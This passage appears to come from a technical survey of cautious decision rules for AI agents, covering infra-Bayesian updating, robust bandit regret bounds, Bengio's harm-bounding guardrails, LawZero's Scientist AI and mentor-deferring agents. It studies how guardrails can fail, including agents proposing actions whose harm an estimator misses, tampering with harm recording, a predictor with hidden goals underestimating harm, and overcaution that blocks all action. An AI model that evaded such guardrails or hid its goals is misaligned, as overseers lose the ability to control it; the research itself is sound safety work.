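Gelb (2025) adds in *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment* that agents often have to model one another. If one agent has a perfect model of a second, the second can't have a perfect model of the first, because the second would then contain a perfect model of itself. An agent that modifies its own code faces the same difficulty.

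How much harm this does depends on the kind of error. Gelb describes an agent that assumes a coin has a fixed but unknown bias. After seeing h heads in n tosses, it gives the next head a probability of (h + 1) / (n + 2). If the coin in fact alternates between heads and tails, the agent's estimate settles at 1/2, which is the correct long-run frequency of heads, though it is wrong for each individual toss. The coin could instead give 1 head, then 2 tails, 4 heads, 8 tails and so on, with each run twice as long as the last. At the end of each run, the agent then gives a probability of about 2/3 to the side that will not appear in the next run. More data never correct this, because the agent takes longer to recover each time.

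A commenter on Gelb's essay questions whether an agent needs to run a model to learn that it is true. In the commenter's example, an unknown function takes a network of n points and returns either the size of the largest group in which every pair is linked or the size of the largest group in which no pair is. Both are very hard to compute for large networks. But an agent that can choose the network can tell which function it has by submitting one in which every pair is linked, since the first function would return n and the second would return 1. Another commenter replies that such cases are contrived, and that any list of hypotheses that people could write down and an agent could learn from is very unlikely to include an exact description of the universe.

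The reply is convincing about exact descriptions, but an averaging agent may do well enough with approximate ones, as it does with the alternating coin. Gelb's other main example has a similar limitation. Bob, who averages, can bet on the answer to a yes-or-no question, winning $1.10 if he is right and losing $1 if he is wrong. There are two possible questions, and he thinks yes and no are equally likely for each, so he expects to gain 5 cents. But Omega, who can predict both the answers and Bob's bets, asks a question Bob will get wrong if there is one. Bob wins only when he would be right about both, which happens a quarter of the time, so he loses 47.5 cents on average. An infra-Bayesian agent allows for any way of choosing the question and refuses to bet. However, Bob loses because his models leave out the possibility that someone is choosing questions to beat him. If he gave that possibility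 enough weight, he would also refuse, and he could do this without a perfect model of Omega.

### An update that keeps plans consistent

A worst-case agent that updates each distribution separately can abandon its plan. Infra-Bayesianism prevents this by tracking the reward the agent would have received if events had gone differently.

Diffractor and Vanessa explain the method with a coin game. The agent sees a fair coin land and then says "heads" or "tails". It is in one of two environments and has no probabilities for which one. In the copy environment, it earns 1 for naming the side that came up and 0 otherwise. In the reverse-heads environment, if the coin lands heads, it earns 1 for saying "tails" and 0 for saying "heads"; if the coin lands tails, it earns 0.5 whatever it says.

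Before the toss, the agent can see that it should say "tails" if the coin lands tails, since this helps in one environment and makes no difference in the other. If it also says "tails" when the coin lands heads, it expects 0.5 in the copy environment and 0.75 in the other, so it guarantees 0.5. If it says "heads" when the coin lands heads, it expects 1 and 0.25, so it guarantees 0.25. The best plan is therefore to say "tails" however the coin lands.

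Suppose the coin lands heads. Each answer now earns 1 in one environment and 0 in the other, so an agent that considers only the remaining possibilities sees no difference between the answers. An infra-Bayesian agent adds an *offset* for what it would have earned on tails, which is 1 in the copy environment and 0.5 in the other. Tails had a probability of one half, so the offsets are 0.5 and 0.25.

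| Answer after heads | Copy | Reverse heads | Guaranteed |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Tails" | 0.5 + 0 = 0.5 | 0.25 + 0.5 = 0.75 | 0.5 |
| "Heads" | 0.5 + 0.5 = 1 | 0.25 + 0 = 0.25 | 0.25 |

The figures are the same as before the toss, so the agent keeps to its plan.

In general, each member of the set is a pair (λμ, b), where μ is a probability distribution over complete histories, λ is a weight and b is the offset. The pair gives a plan with return f the score λE[f] + b, where E is the average under μ. The plan's value is its lowest score in the set. When the agent observes something, it keeps only the part of each μ that fits the observation and adds to b the expected return from the excluded histories. It then rescales the whole set. If the set has only one member, this is ordinary Bayesian updating. Gilboa and Schmeidler published an equivalent update rule in 1993, in different notation.

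The same method works for the agent sent to a north or south clinic by a coin toss. Its best plan was to install the repair tool at the south clinic with probability 1/2. If a fraction p of the records is faulty, the agent's offset at the south clinic is 50(1 − p), half of what it would have earned at the north clinic. Doing nothing is worth 50(1 − p), which could be 0. Following the plan adds 25(2p − 1), so the total is always 25. The agent therefore keeps its plan without assuming that the two clinics' faults are unrelated.

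The drawback is that the agent's choice at the south clinic depends on the value of what would have happened at a clinic it will never visit, which it has to remember or recompute. Al-Najjar and Weinstein object to sensitivity to sunk costs, so they might not consider this an improvement.

### The trap bandit experiment

In *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026) built the first working agent of this kind. They tested it on *bandits*, problems in which an agent repeatedly chooses between options called arms and sees the reward from each choice. When they gave the agent a single distribution as a check, its choices exactly matched those of a Bayesian agent.

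In the main experiment, one arm gives 1 point 70 percent of the time and the other 30 percent of the time. The agent doesn't know which arm is which, or whether the world is safe or risky. In a risky world, the agent sometimes loses 1,000 points when it picks the 70 percent arm.

All the agents used ordinary probabilities for which arm gives more reward. The Bayesian agents also had a prior for whether the world was risky, while the infra-Bayesian agent assumed the worst case on that question. Some Bayesian agents were greedy, always choosing the arm with the highest expected value. Others used Thompson sampling, drawing a model at random from the posterior and choosing the best arm under that model.

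| Worlds that are risky | Agent | Prior for a risky world | Catastrophe rate | Median regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | None | 0.04 | 9.6 |
| 99% | Greedy Bayesian | 0.99 | 0.04 | 9.6 |
| 99% | Greedy Bayesian | 0.01 | 0.65 | 609.6 |
| 99% | Thompson sampling | 0.99 | 0.075 | 28.8 |
| 99% | Thompson sampling | 0.01 | 0.645 | 595.2 |
| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | None | 0 | 39.6 |
| 1% | Greedy Bayesian | 0.01 | 0.015 | 0.4 |
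| 1% | Thompson sampling | 0.01 | 0.015 | 1.6 |

When most worlds were risky, the infra-Bayesian agent did as well as a greedy Bayesian agent with the right prior and far better than one with a badly wrong prior. The figures are consistent with runs of 100 choices in which the trap goes off 1 percent of the time. In such runs, each choice of the trapped arm lowers the score by 9.6 points on average. At the median, the infra-Bayesian agent chose the trapped arm once, while the greedy agent with the wrong prior chose it about 63 times, probably until a catastrophe revealed the trap.

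When most worlds were safe, the infra-Bayesian agent's caution greatly reduced its reward. Each choice of the worse arm loses 0.4 points in a safe world, so a median regret of 39.6 means that it chose the worse arm 99 times out of 100. It earned about 30 points when it could have earned 70. It could have learned that the world was safe only by choosing the arm it was avoiding.

The comparison would be more informative if it included a Bayesian agent that was unsure whether the world was risky. Once an agent knows which arm gives the higher reward, that arm has an expected value of 0.7 − 10p, where p is the probability of a risky world, and the other arm has a value of 0.3. The agent therefore avoids the higher-reward arm whenever p is above 4 percent. A Bayesian agent that set p at one half would have been about as cautious as the infra-Bayesian agent in both settings. The experiment shows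 that a confident but wrong prior is dangerous and that worst-case reasoning avoids the danger, but a vague prior would probably have avoided it too.

### Two easier tests

Aryal and colleagues also tested a bandit in which each arm's chance of a reward can change arbitrarily at every step, within 0.3 to 0.7 for arm 1 and 0.4 to 0.8 for arm 2. The infra-Bayesian agent always chooses arm 2, which guarantees an average reward of at least 0.4. Its worst-case regret was lower than that of the Bayesian agents, but each of those agents had a prior that put all its weight on one pair of extreme values, such as 0.7 for arm 1 and 0.4 for arm 2. An agent with that prior will choose arm 1.

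Aryal and colleagues acknowledge that a uniform prior would also pick arm 2. Minimax regret would too, since arm 2 can fall short by at most 0.3 per step and arm 1 by as much as 0.5. The test is therefore little evidence about which rule is better. It does show that a worst-case agent would keep choosing arm 2 even if arm 1 paid more for a thousand steps in a row. Aryal and colleagues consider this correct, since an adversary might be making arm 1 look attractive in order to exploit the agent later. If the payments came from two fixed machines, sticking with arm 2 would be a serious mistake.

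Aryal and colleagues' last test was Newcomb's problem, in which the agent can take just a closed box, or both that box and an open one containing $1. A predictor has already put $10 in the closed box if it expected the agent to take only that box, and nothing otherwise. If the predictor is right with probability q, taking one box earns $10q on average and taking both earns $(11 − 10q), so taking one is better when q is above 0.55. The infra-Bayesian agent chose correctly at every level of accuracy. But they had given it the payoffs, the predictor's accuracy and the way the prediction depends on its policy, so it had nothing to learn.

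The paper's agent handles only problems with a few possible outcomes, few hypotheses and no effects that carry over from one step to the next. The paper leaves tasks with several connected steps, such as a staged migration, to later work.

### What a robust learner can guarantee

An agent that assumes the worst can still learn if it has several hypotheses about what the worst could be. Kosoy (2024), in *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits*, gives the example of an agent that sets a city's traffic lights each day. The average number of leisure trips that residents of one neighbourhood make stays constant, but the split between the beach and the cinema changes unpredictably and may depend on the lights. The agent can learn the average number of trips while assuming the worst about the split.

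Problems of this kind are now called *robust bandits*. The agent's regret is the difference between what it earns and what it could have guaranteed if it had known the true hypothesis from the start. Kosoy proved that for a broad class of these problems, total regret over N rounds grows roughly as √N, so the average regret per round shrinks towards zero, halving each time the number of rounds quadruples.

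*Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (Appel and Kosoy, 2025) extends the theory to agents that take several steps in each episode. With S states, A actions, H steps per episode and T episodes, its bound on regret grows as H√(S³AT), apart from logarithmic factors. The best earlier bound grew as H²(SAT²)^(1/3). The new bound grows more slowly with T, but it can take many episodes to become the smaller of the two. With 100 states, 3 actions and 10 steps per episode, it takes about 300 million, ignoring constants and logarithms.

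These guarantees are less pessimistic than they sound, because several hypotheses can be true at once. If no more than 4 percent of record batches ever clash, then "at most half of batches clash" and "at most 5 percent clash" are both true. An agent with low regret under every hypothesis will eventually do about as well as the 5 percent hypothesis guarantees. The agent in the changing bandit couldn't improve this way because it had only one hypothesis.

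Low regret in this sense doesn't mean that the agent did as well as it could have. If drivers happen to behave well all year, an agent can have no regret and still earn much less than it would have with the best settings. Appel and Kosoy chose this weaker standard because, in some problems of this kind, regret measured against the best action in hindsight must grow exponentially with the length of an episode.

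Their algorithm is also too slow to run on large problems. *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits* (Kosoy and Pathak, 2026) gives a fast algorithm for a special case, with regret that grows roughly as √T, where T is the number of rounds. In this case, the reward and the constraints on average outcomes are linear, and the set of possible arms and the set of possible outcomes are each a ball. The algorithm keeps a region of average outcomes that fit its experience. It chooses the arm whose worst outcome within this region is best, plays that arm repeatedly, and enlarges the region if the results fall too far outside it. Kosoy and Pathak had proved a bound of about T^(2/3), which OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra improved to √T.

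Small changes to this case make the problem NP-hard, such as replacing the ball of outcomes with a simplex, the set of all ways to divide probability among a fixed number of results. A simplex is a natural way to describe a migration that can end in success, minor clashes or failure. Kosoy and Pathak also found a problem in which choosing the best arm is easy for an agent that knows the true hypothesis, but learning is hard for one that doesn't. Designers may therefore have to simplify a problem heavily before they can use these methods, which brings back some of the modelling errors the theory was meant to handle.

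### Criticism of the programme

Early critics complained that infra-Bayesianism had produced many definitions but few theorems showing that its agents do anything better than older kinds of agents. The regret bounds of 2024 to 2026 partly answer that complaint. Critics also doubt that the theory will help anyone predict or control real AI systems, which developers train by methods they understand poorly. Such a system might be very capable without being close to any ideal agent, Bayesian or infra-Bayesian. Supporters hope that a better theory will lead to training methods that produce systems people can prove things about, but nobody has yet connected infra-Bayesianism to the training of a large model.

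Another objection is that an agent that can't list every possibility can't list the worst one either, and that a person who planned for the worst conceivable case would plan for a stroke in the next few seconds. Defenders answer that an infra-Bayesian agent can learn a hypothesis that limits the chance of a stroke, and assumes the worst only about what no hypothesis limits. This is a good answer to the worry that the agent would never act, but the designer still has to choose the hypotheses, their prior probabilities and what each one leaves open. In the hospital example, the agent migrated right away because its designer thought the documentation was probably reliable.

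Infra-Bayesian physicalism, Kosoy's extension of the theory to agents that are part of the physical world, has a more disturbing consequence. Its agents act as if no event had negative value. An agent that assumes the worst about everything it hasn't observed will assume that countless copies of any given suffering already exist somewhere. If each further copy adds little harm, causing one more seems to make almost no difference. The agent makes no such assumption about good events, so it would accept terrible harm for a trivial benefit. The theory's developers acknowledge the problem but say it arises only if the agent's uncertainty allows anything at all to exist out of sight. They say they don't yet know whether the theory needs that assumption.

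Infra-Bayesianism doesn't solve the problem of traps, which is its most serious gap for an agent with access to live systems. The regret bounds apply to problems in which the same guarantees remain available in every round or episode, so no mistake is permanent. Kosoy and Pathak's algorithm relies on this because it begins by trying arms it knows nothing about and keeps its worst-case estimates deliberately optimistic until experience corrects them. That is an efficient way to learn how a city's drivers respond to traffic lights, but an agent that used it at the hospital could migrate the records and only then discover the hidden fault.

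## Vetoing actions that a plausible model calls harmful

A designer can let one system choose actions by whatever rule works best, and have a guardrail check each action for harm before the system takes it. The guardrail checks actions as they are chosen because nobody can test a system in advance on every situation it might meet. The world models may give different estimates of the harm, so the guardrail needs its own rule for combining them.

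In *Towards a Cautious Scientist AI with Convergent Safety Bounds* (February 2024), Bengio proposed rejecting any action that at least one plausible model predicts will cause major harm, such as deaths. If the true model is plausible, a thorough search that finds no plausible model predicting such harm shows that the action will not cause it. Later that year, Bengio and colleagues proved theorems based on this idea and tested it in a small simulation.

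### From a vote to a veto

Their committee of experts, in which one unknown member has the right theory, shows how a vote can go wrong. Suppose the committee has twenty members. The member with the right theory is certain that an action will cause harm, and the other nineteen see no risk. The average estimate is 5 percent, so a guardrail with a 10 percent threshold allows the action, which causes harm. A guardrail that used the highest estimate would have blocked it.

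The highest harm estimate is only useful if implausible models are excluded, so Bengio and colleagues use the posterior to decide which models to include. They sort the models from most to least probable and keep a model if its posterior is at least α times the total posterior of that model and all those above it, where α is a number between 0 and 1 that the designer picks. The kept models form the *α-set*, and the guardrail uses the highest harm probability that any of them assigns.

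In the hospital example, suppose harm means that a patient misses an operation. The last column shows each model's posterior as a share of the running total. The guardrail compares this share with α.

| Model | Posterior | Probability that migrating now causes harm | Share of running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: compatible | 0.80 | 0 | 1 |
| 2: minor clashes | 0.15 | 0.02 | 0.158 |
| 3: hidden fault | 0.05 | 1 | 0.05 |

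The average harm probability is 0.15 × 0.02 + 0.05 × 1 = 0.053, so a guardrail that averages allows the migration at a threshold of 0.1. A guardrail that uses the highest estimate in the set also allows it with α = 0.1, because model 3 drops out and the highest remaining estimate is 0.02. With α = 0.05, model 3 barely stays in, so the highest estimate is 1 and this guardrail blocks the migration.

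In this example the α-set with α = 0.1 is less cautious than averaging, because it ignores model 3, while averaging gives that model some weight. The same setting would also drop ten of the twenty equally plausible experts, because the tenth expert on the list has a tenth of the running total and the eleventh has less. The order of tied models is arbitrary, so the expert who is right could be dropped by chance. Keeping all twenty requires an α of 0.05 or less.

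The set is always finite, even if the list of models is infinite. Each model added to the set raises the running total of posterior probability by a factor of at least 1/(1 − α), and the total can't exceed 1. If the most probable model has a posterior of 0.80, the set contains at most 5 models at α = 0.05 and at most 45 at α = 0.005. However, Bengio and colleagues say that approximating the set is much harder than approximating the posterior.

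### The guarantee for independent data

The first theorem applies when observations are independent draws from the true model. It uses a simpler guardrail, which multiplies each model's posterior probability by its harm probability and uses the harm probability from the model with the largest product. For migrating now, the products are 0, 0.003 and 0.05, so the guardrail uses model 3's harm probability and blocks the migration.

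With enough data, this estimate is never below the true probability of harm. The proof takes one line once the true model has the highest posterior, which eventually happens. Write p* for the true model's posterior and h* for its harm probability, and write p and h for those of the model the guardrail picked. Then

p* × h ≥ p × h ≥ p* × h*.

The first step holds because no model has a higher posterior than the true one, and the second holds because the guardrail picked the model with the largest product. Dividing by p* gives h ≥ h*.

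The theorem requires a countable set of models, a prior above zero for the true model, and models that all make different predictions about the data. The last condition fails for the hospital, because the three models make the same predictions about its logs. The theorem also doesn't specify how much data is enough. Once there is enough for it to apply, the true model's posterior probability is approaching 1, so an average over the models would also be close to the truth.

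### The guarantee for an agent's own data

What an agent observes usually depends on its earlier actions, so its data are not independent draws. As a result, the posterior probability of the true model may never approach 1. Bengio and colleagues instead use the weaker fact that this probability rarely falls close to zero.

If the data come from the true model, 1 divided by that model's posterior never rises on average from one observation to the next. Bengio and colleagues compare this number to the price of a stock that nobody can expect to profit from holding. If such a stock had more than a 10 percent chance of ever reaching ten times its starting price, an investor could buy it, sell at that point, and make money on average. The same reasoning gives Ville's inequality, which implies that with probability at least 1 − δ, the true model's posterior never falls below δ times its prior.

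So if a designer sets α below δ times that prior, then with probability at least 1 − δ, the true model stays in the α-set at every step. In that case, an action's highest harm probability under any model in the set is never lower than its true harm probability.

This requires a much smaller α than the one that blocked the migration. If model 3 is true and had a prior of 5 percent, and the designer accepts δ = 0.1, then α must be below 0.005. At α = 0.05, model 3 is in the set today, but a small amount of misleading data could remove it. With that α and the same δ, the guarantee holds only if the true model's prior was above 50 percent.

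Since the designer doesn't know which model is true, α has to be low enough for the least probable model that the guarantee should cover. In his February 2024 essay, Bengio suggests a prior that halves with each extra bit needed to write a model down. If the true model takes 100 bits, about a dozen typed characters, its prior is about 8 × 10⁻³¹, and with δ = 0.1, α must be below 8 × 10⁻³². A guardrail that sensitive would have to account for a great many models with almost no support.

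A better proof couldn't improve this much, because the bound on the posterior is already nearly as tight as possible. Suppose the true model has a prior of 5 percent and gives the first observation a 10 percent chance, while its only rival predicted that observation with certainty. If the two models make identical predictions from then on, the true model's posterior drops to about 0.5 percent and stays there. Bengio and colleagues also prove a bound that needs no α-set. It equals the largest product of posterior and harm probability, divided by δ times the true model's prior. For the hospital, that gives 0.05 / 0.005 = 10, which is useless because a probability can't exceed 1 anyway.

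Even when a guarantee holds, it limits only the risk of each action. If an agent takes 25 actions and each has an independent 10 percent chance of causing harm, the chance of at least one harmful event is about 93 percent.

The α-set can also help prevent tampering. Suppose that in one model harm means a patient missing an operation, and in another it means the hospital's software recording a missed operation. While the recording works, the two models make the same predictions, so data can't change the odds between them. A guardrail that averaged across models would give the first model little weight if its prior was low. With a small enough α, both models probably stay in the set until the recording first fails. If switching off the recording is harmful under the first model, a guardrail that uses the set can block the first attempt.

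### The exploding bandit

Bengio and colleagues tested the guardrails on a bandit with ten arms. For each arm, the agent can see which of ten features are present. An arm's average reward is the number of its present features that are on a hidden list, and each actual reward varies around that average with a standard deviation of 1. There are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible lists, and each defines one world model. The agent starts with equal probabilities for all of them, updates after each reward, and picks arms at random with a preference for those it expects to give higher rewards.

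The bandit explodes and the episode ends if a reward exceeds the average the researchers expected the best arm to have. Pulling an arm with exactly that average therefore causes an explosion half the time, and pulling one that averages a point less causes an explosion 16 percent of the time. The researchers designed the task this way to imitate cases where profit conflicts with safety.

An episode lasts at most 25 steps, and ends early if the guardrail rejects every arm. The researchers ran 10,000 episodes with several thresholds and compared four guardrails:

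| Guardrail | Harm estimate it uses | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Knows the true model | True probability | Almost no deaths at low thresholds, many at 0.1 |
| Averaging | Average over the posterior | No deaths at low thresholds, frequent deaths at higher ones |
| Largest product | That of the model with the largest product of posterior and harm | Very cautious, like the α-set with a low α |
| α-set | Highest in the set | Depends strongly on α |

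With α close to 0, the α-set guardrail rejected almost every action, so the agent rarely died but earned little reward. With α close to 1, it rejected very few actions and the agent often died. Reward rose with α, except at a threshold of 0.1, where the reward lost to early deaths eventually exceeded the reward gained from having fewer actions rejected. For middling α, the results were close to those of averaging, sometimes with more deaths and less reward and sometimes the reverse.

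So the experiment shows how much a designer can change an agent's behaviour by moving α, but not that the α-set is better than averaging. The theorem's guarantee also didn't apply to most of the settings. Each model had a prior of 1/1,024, so with δ = 0.1 the guarantee holds only for α below about 0.0001, and above 0.001 the theorem guarantees nothing. The middle settings that did about as well as averaging are far above that.

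The test was also unusually favorable to averaging because the agent's prior was exactly right: the researchers drew the hidden list at random from the same 1,024 lists that the agent considered equally likely. The case for a veto is strongest when the prior is badly wrong, as it was for some agents in the trap bandit experiment. A more informative version of the exploding bandit would use an agent whose prior gives the true list almost no probability.

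Another result shows that a guardrail's overall score can hide its errors on dangerous actions. In a separate run with no guardrail and arms picked at random, the researchers checked how often the highest estimate in the set was above the true harm probability. At larger values of α, the estimate exceeded it much more often than the theorem requires. But for actions with a true harm probability of 0.5, the estimate was usually too low. The good overall score came from less dangerous actions, where an overestimate hardly matters.

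### Overcaution and other open problems

Bengio and colleagues list overcaution first among their open problems. A simple model can fit any amount of data and still predict harm from a harmless action, and the theorems don't limit how often this happens. A guardrail that blocked every action would satisfy them. Bengio and colleagues suggest letting the agent learn from a mentor who demonstrates safe behaviour. The discussion of caution's drawbacks covers how fast blocking increases as the list of models grows.

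Their other problems concern what it would take to build the guardrail:

- **Computing the posterior.** Exact calculation is hopeless for realistic models, so they would train a neural network to estimate it.
- **Finding the cautious model.** The guardrail has to search for a plausible model that predicts harm each time the agent proposes something.
- **Working with partial models.** A complete model of the world is too large to handle, and people manage with short stories about what might go wrong.
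- **Defining harm.** Designers will probably describe harm in ordinary language, which has more than one reading.
- **Allowing for errors.** An agent might learn to propose actions whose harm the estimator misses.

Matt MacDermott, one of the paper's authors, described it on the Alignment Forum as basically maths with some toy experiments, and expected many readers to say that building the Bayesian oracle is the hard part. Bengio is more hopeful in *Bounding the probability of harm from an AI to create a guardrail*. He points out that more computation brings the estimates closer to the exact posterior, so this kind of safety could improve as computers do, while most catastrophic scenarios get worse as AI becomes more powerful. More computation helps when the posterior is hard to calculate, but not in the hospital case, where the exact posterior is already known and the problem is a lack of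 data about migrating.

In the February 2024 essay, Bengio argues that wrongly treating a bad model as plausible only makes the guardrail too cautious, while missing a good one can make it confidently wrong about harm. Missing models are also harder to notice. If a neural network proposes the models, it almost never proposes one to which it gives a tiny probability, so training gets no signal to correct the error. Bengio would search more widely than the network's own proposals, and would have the system read the scientific literature so that it misses only the theories that people have missed too. Reading the literature probably wouldn't reveal the pharmacy's nightly link to the old records, though the pharmacist may know about it.

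### If the true model is missing

All of these guarantees require the true model to be on the list. An example from Bengio and colleagues' appendix, applied here to the hospital, shows what can happen otherwise. Suppose half of all record batches clash, but the guardrail has only two models, which put the rate at 10 percent and 90 percent. Each clean batch multiplies the odds in favour of the 10 percent model by nine, and each clash divides them by nine. Once there have been three more clean batches than clashes, the odds are 729 to 1. With α = 0.1, only the 10 percent model is left in the set, so the guardrail puts the risk for the next batch at 0.1 when it is really 0.5.

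More data won't fix this. After a run of clashes, the other model becomes more probable, and the odds swing back and forth forever, eventually passing any limit in both directions. However small the designer makes α, the set will sometimes contain only the wrong optimistic model.

Critics have raised the same point about realistic cases, where perhaps no model is entirely correct and the most probable model could keep changing. Diffractor and Vanessa's argument about infra-Bayesianism also applies here: a system that is part of the world can't run an exact model of it. Bengio answers that the models can be computer programs of any length, so the list should include a correct explanation, or at least the best one a person could conceive. But the best explanation people can conceive may still be wrong, and the theorem is about the true one. Even if the true explanation is on the list, it may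 not stay in the set. A program that takes a million bits to write down has a prior above zero, but no usable α would keep it in.

A veto may work better than this suggests when the correct model is missing. The guardrail blocks a harmful action if any model in the set predicts enough harm, even for the wrong reason. If the real danger is the pharmacy's software, a guardrail that keeps model 3 still stops the migration, because model 3 predicts disaster from a fault that doesn't exist. This is a practical argument for a veto over an average, but no theorem ensures that the set will contain a model that predicts enough harm when one is needed. Progress on partial models might help, since Bengio and colleagues hope it would remove the need for a single model that gets everything right.

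### LawZero's Scientist AI

Bengio is now scientific director of LawZero, a nonprofit developing a system called Scientist AI, which would predict what will happen without having goals of its own. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) presents Scientist AI as a guardrail that would examine other AI systems' actions and block those that may cause harm.

The formal safety case in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) averages over causal models of the world instead of giving each plausible model a veto. It does this with a predictor trained to approximate the Bayesian posterior. A guardrail uses the predictor to estimate the probability of harm if the system releases an answer and if it withholds the answer. The guardrail converts both probabilities to log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), and withholds the answer if releasing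 it would raise the log-odds by more than a set limit. Applying this comparison to actions requires a safe default in place of withholding.

Suppose leaving the hospital's records alone carries a 1 percent risk of harm. Migrating now has an average risk of 5.3 percent, which raises the log-odds of harm by about 1.7. If the limit is 1, the guardrail blocks the migration. If the old system is less reliable and leaving the records alone carries a 4 percent risk, the rise is only about 0.3 and the migration goes ahead. Model 3 predicts certain harm from migrating in both cases, but the guardrail weights that prediction by the model's posterior. This avoids much of the overcaution of a veto, but it doesn't preserve the veto's bound on harm under the true model.

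The safety case is more cautious about the predictor's errors. Because a neural network only approximates the posterior, the safety case proposes adding a safety margin to each estimate and withholding answers when the uncertainty is large. If the guardrail used a plain threshold of 0.1 and the estimate of 0.053 could be wrong by 0.06, the guardrail would block the migration. The safety case also proves that, with enough training, the predictor will rarely be confident where the exact posterior is not, for example by putting a risk below 5 percent when the posterior puts it above 10 percent. The proof assumes the predictor converges to the posterior on nearly all the questions people ask it.

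The main theorem is about a different danger, that training might produce a predictor with hidden goals. Such a predictor would have to underestimate harm in a coordinated way across many answers. The theorem bounds the probability of getting one by the product of two numbers. The first is the share of dangerous predictors, before training, among predictors with similar errors. The second is the factor by which training could increase that share. The authors argue that both are small, partly because training never rewards the predictor for the effects of its answers. As an illustration, they imagine a chatbot that harms 100 users over 100 turns of conversation each. If one predictor in a hundred made any given error, and the errors were independent, the chance of all 10,000 would be 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰. But errors from a single network are unlikely to be independent. The authors acknowledge that neither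 number in the theorem can be calculated directly in practice.

A separate assumption covers the combined effect of the guardrail's many decisions. If 25 releases each raised the log-odds of harm by 0.1, and the increases added up, the odds of harm would end up about twelve times as high, though no single release looked dangerous. The authors suggest dividing a total risk budget among the releases, but leave the details to later work.

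The safety case also assumes that a correct model is on the list, on the grounds that natural language, mathematics and computer code can together express any known scientific theory. Even if a correct model is on the list, the safety case measures safety by the posterior's estimate of harm, not by the true probability. It leaves open whether the data are good enough for the posterior to reveal a hazard, and it does not cover harm from honest mistakes caused by too little data. If the hospital's records do contain the hidden fault, a Scientist AI that gave the fault a probability of 5 percent and allowed the migration would have made that kind of mistake.

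## Two cautious agents that defer to a mentor

A guardrail can stop the hospital's agent from migrating the records, but it can't supply the missing data about what a migration would do. Agents normally get such data by trial and error, which is dangerous when some errors are permanent. An agent too cautious to try anything new would avoid the danger but never learn. Two designs, from 2020 and 2026, address both problems with a *mentor*, a person or trusted policy that can choose an action for the agent. The mentor explores, and the agent is wary of anything the mentor hasn't done.

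### Why trial and error fails when there are traps

*Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) describes two environments. In one, action A earns a point at every step, and action B leads to a trap where the agent earns nothing from then on. In the other, the actions are swapped. An agent can find out which environment it is in only by acting, so it can't reliably avoid the trap. Over 1,000 steps, an agent that tosses a coin for its first action loses at least 500 points on average in each environment, and an agent that favours either action loses more than that in one of them. No learning method can therefore guarantee low regret in both.

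Researchers who prove regret bounds therefore have to assume the problem doesn't arise or give the agent some outside information. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) sorts their methods into three groups. Most assume that the agent can recover from any error, perhaps because someone resets it from time to time. Others give the agent advance knowledge of what is dangerous or a policy known to be safe. A few let it ask for help.

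We can also use a weaker standard, *asymptotic optimality*. An agent meets it if, in every environment a computer could simulate, the agent eventually does as well as possible from the position it has reached. An agent stuck in a trap meets this standard because nothing it does matters any more. Even so, Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020) prove in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* that an agent guaranteed to meet it will end up destroyed or incapacitated.

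Their proof shows that such an agent must keep trying everything. Suppose it tries some sequence of actions five times and then never again, despite endless opportunities. Its experience would be the same in an environment where a sixth try brings the highest possible reward forever. In that environment it would never get the reward, so it would not be asymptotically optimal. It therefore has to make the sixth try, and by the same reasoning every later one. If a sequence has a 1 percent chance of destroying the agent each time, the chance of surviving 1,000 tries is about 0.004 percent. The agent can survive forever only if it loses the ability to destroy itself, which Cohen and colleagues count as incapacitation. The theorem assumes that the true environment doesn't already offer near-maximal rewards forever.

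An agent that averages over its models isn't asymptotically optimal, and it may stop exploring. In an example from the same paper, one action always gives a reward of ½. The other gives 0 forever, with prior probability one half, or gives 0 until some unknown time and 1 from then on. At the start, the second action is worth trying. If it still gives 0 at step 100, the chance that it will ever give 1 is below 1 percent, and it is no longer worth trying. This agent avoids harm by giving up on an action that might be better. In an environment with traps, its prior determines whether it gives up soon enough.

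### What a mentor makes possible

Kosoy proved a regret bound for an agent that can delegate single actions to an advisor. The advisor must never enter a trap, and must have at least a small chance of taking the best long-term action. The agent draws a hypothesis from its posterior and follows the best policy for it. If any hypothesis the agent hasn't ruled out implies that the advisor would never take the action the agent is about to take, the agent delegates instead. With a planning horizon of h steps, total regret grows as h^(3/4) and the number of delegations as h^(1/4). If h rises from 10,000 to 160 million, regret grows about 1,400-fold but delegations only about 11-fold.

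This result covers only finite lists of hypotheses and states. In a finite world, an agent with enough time could ask about every state, but a real hospital is never in exactly the same state twice. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (2024) shows that in such settings, an agent that asks on a vanishing share of steps is nearly certain to cause a catastrophe in the worst case, even if the mentor can always avoid one.

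The agent can do better if what it learns in one state also applies to similar states. Plaut and colleagues prove that, in this case, an agent can approach its mentor's performance while asking less and less often, even with infinitely many states and permanent errors. The guarantee weakens quickly as n, the number of values needed to describe a state, increases. Total regret over T steps grows as T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)), so halving the average regret per step takes 16 times as many steps when n is 1 and about four million times as many when n is 10. The measure of similarity also has to capture the differences that matter. Two hospitals could look almost identical to the agent even though only one has a pharmacy that reads the old records.

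Cohen, Catt and Hutter took another approach with Mentee, an agent that can consider any computable environment. It hands control to its mentor more often when it expects to learn more from watching. Its performance eventually matches or exceeds the mentor's, and in a simple test with a weak mentor it did better than the mentor and the asymptotically optimal agents. But when Mentee acts for itself, it averages over its models, so it could still carry out an unprecedented plan if the plan's expected value under its posterior were high enough.

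### The pessimistic agent

*Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) adds a worst-case rule to prevent this. The agent selects world models in order of probability, starting with the most probable, until their combined posterior exceeds a threshold β that the designer sets. It then finds the policy with the highest worst-case value across those models.

The choice of β can lead to any of the hospital's three actions, as can the choice of posterior cut-off discussed under maximin. The agent prefers to migrate now if β is below 0.80, to migrate in stages if β is from 0.80 to just under 0.95, and to leave the records alone if β is higher.

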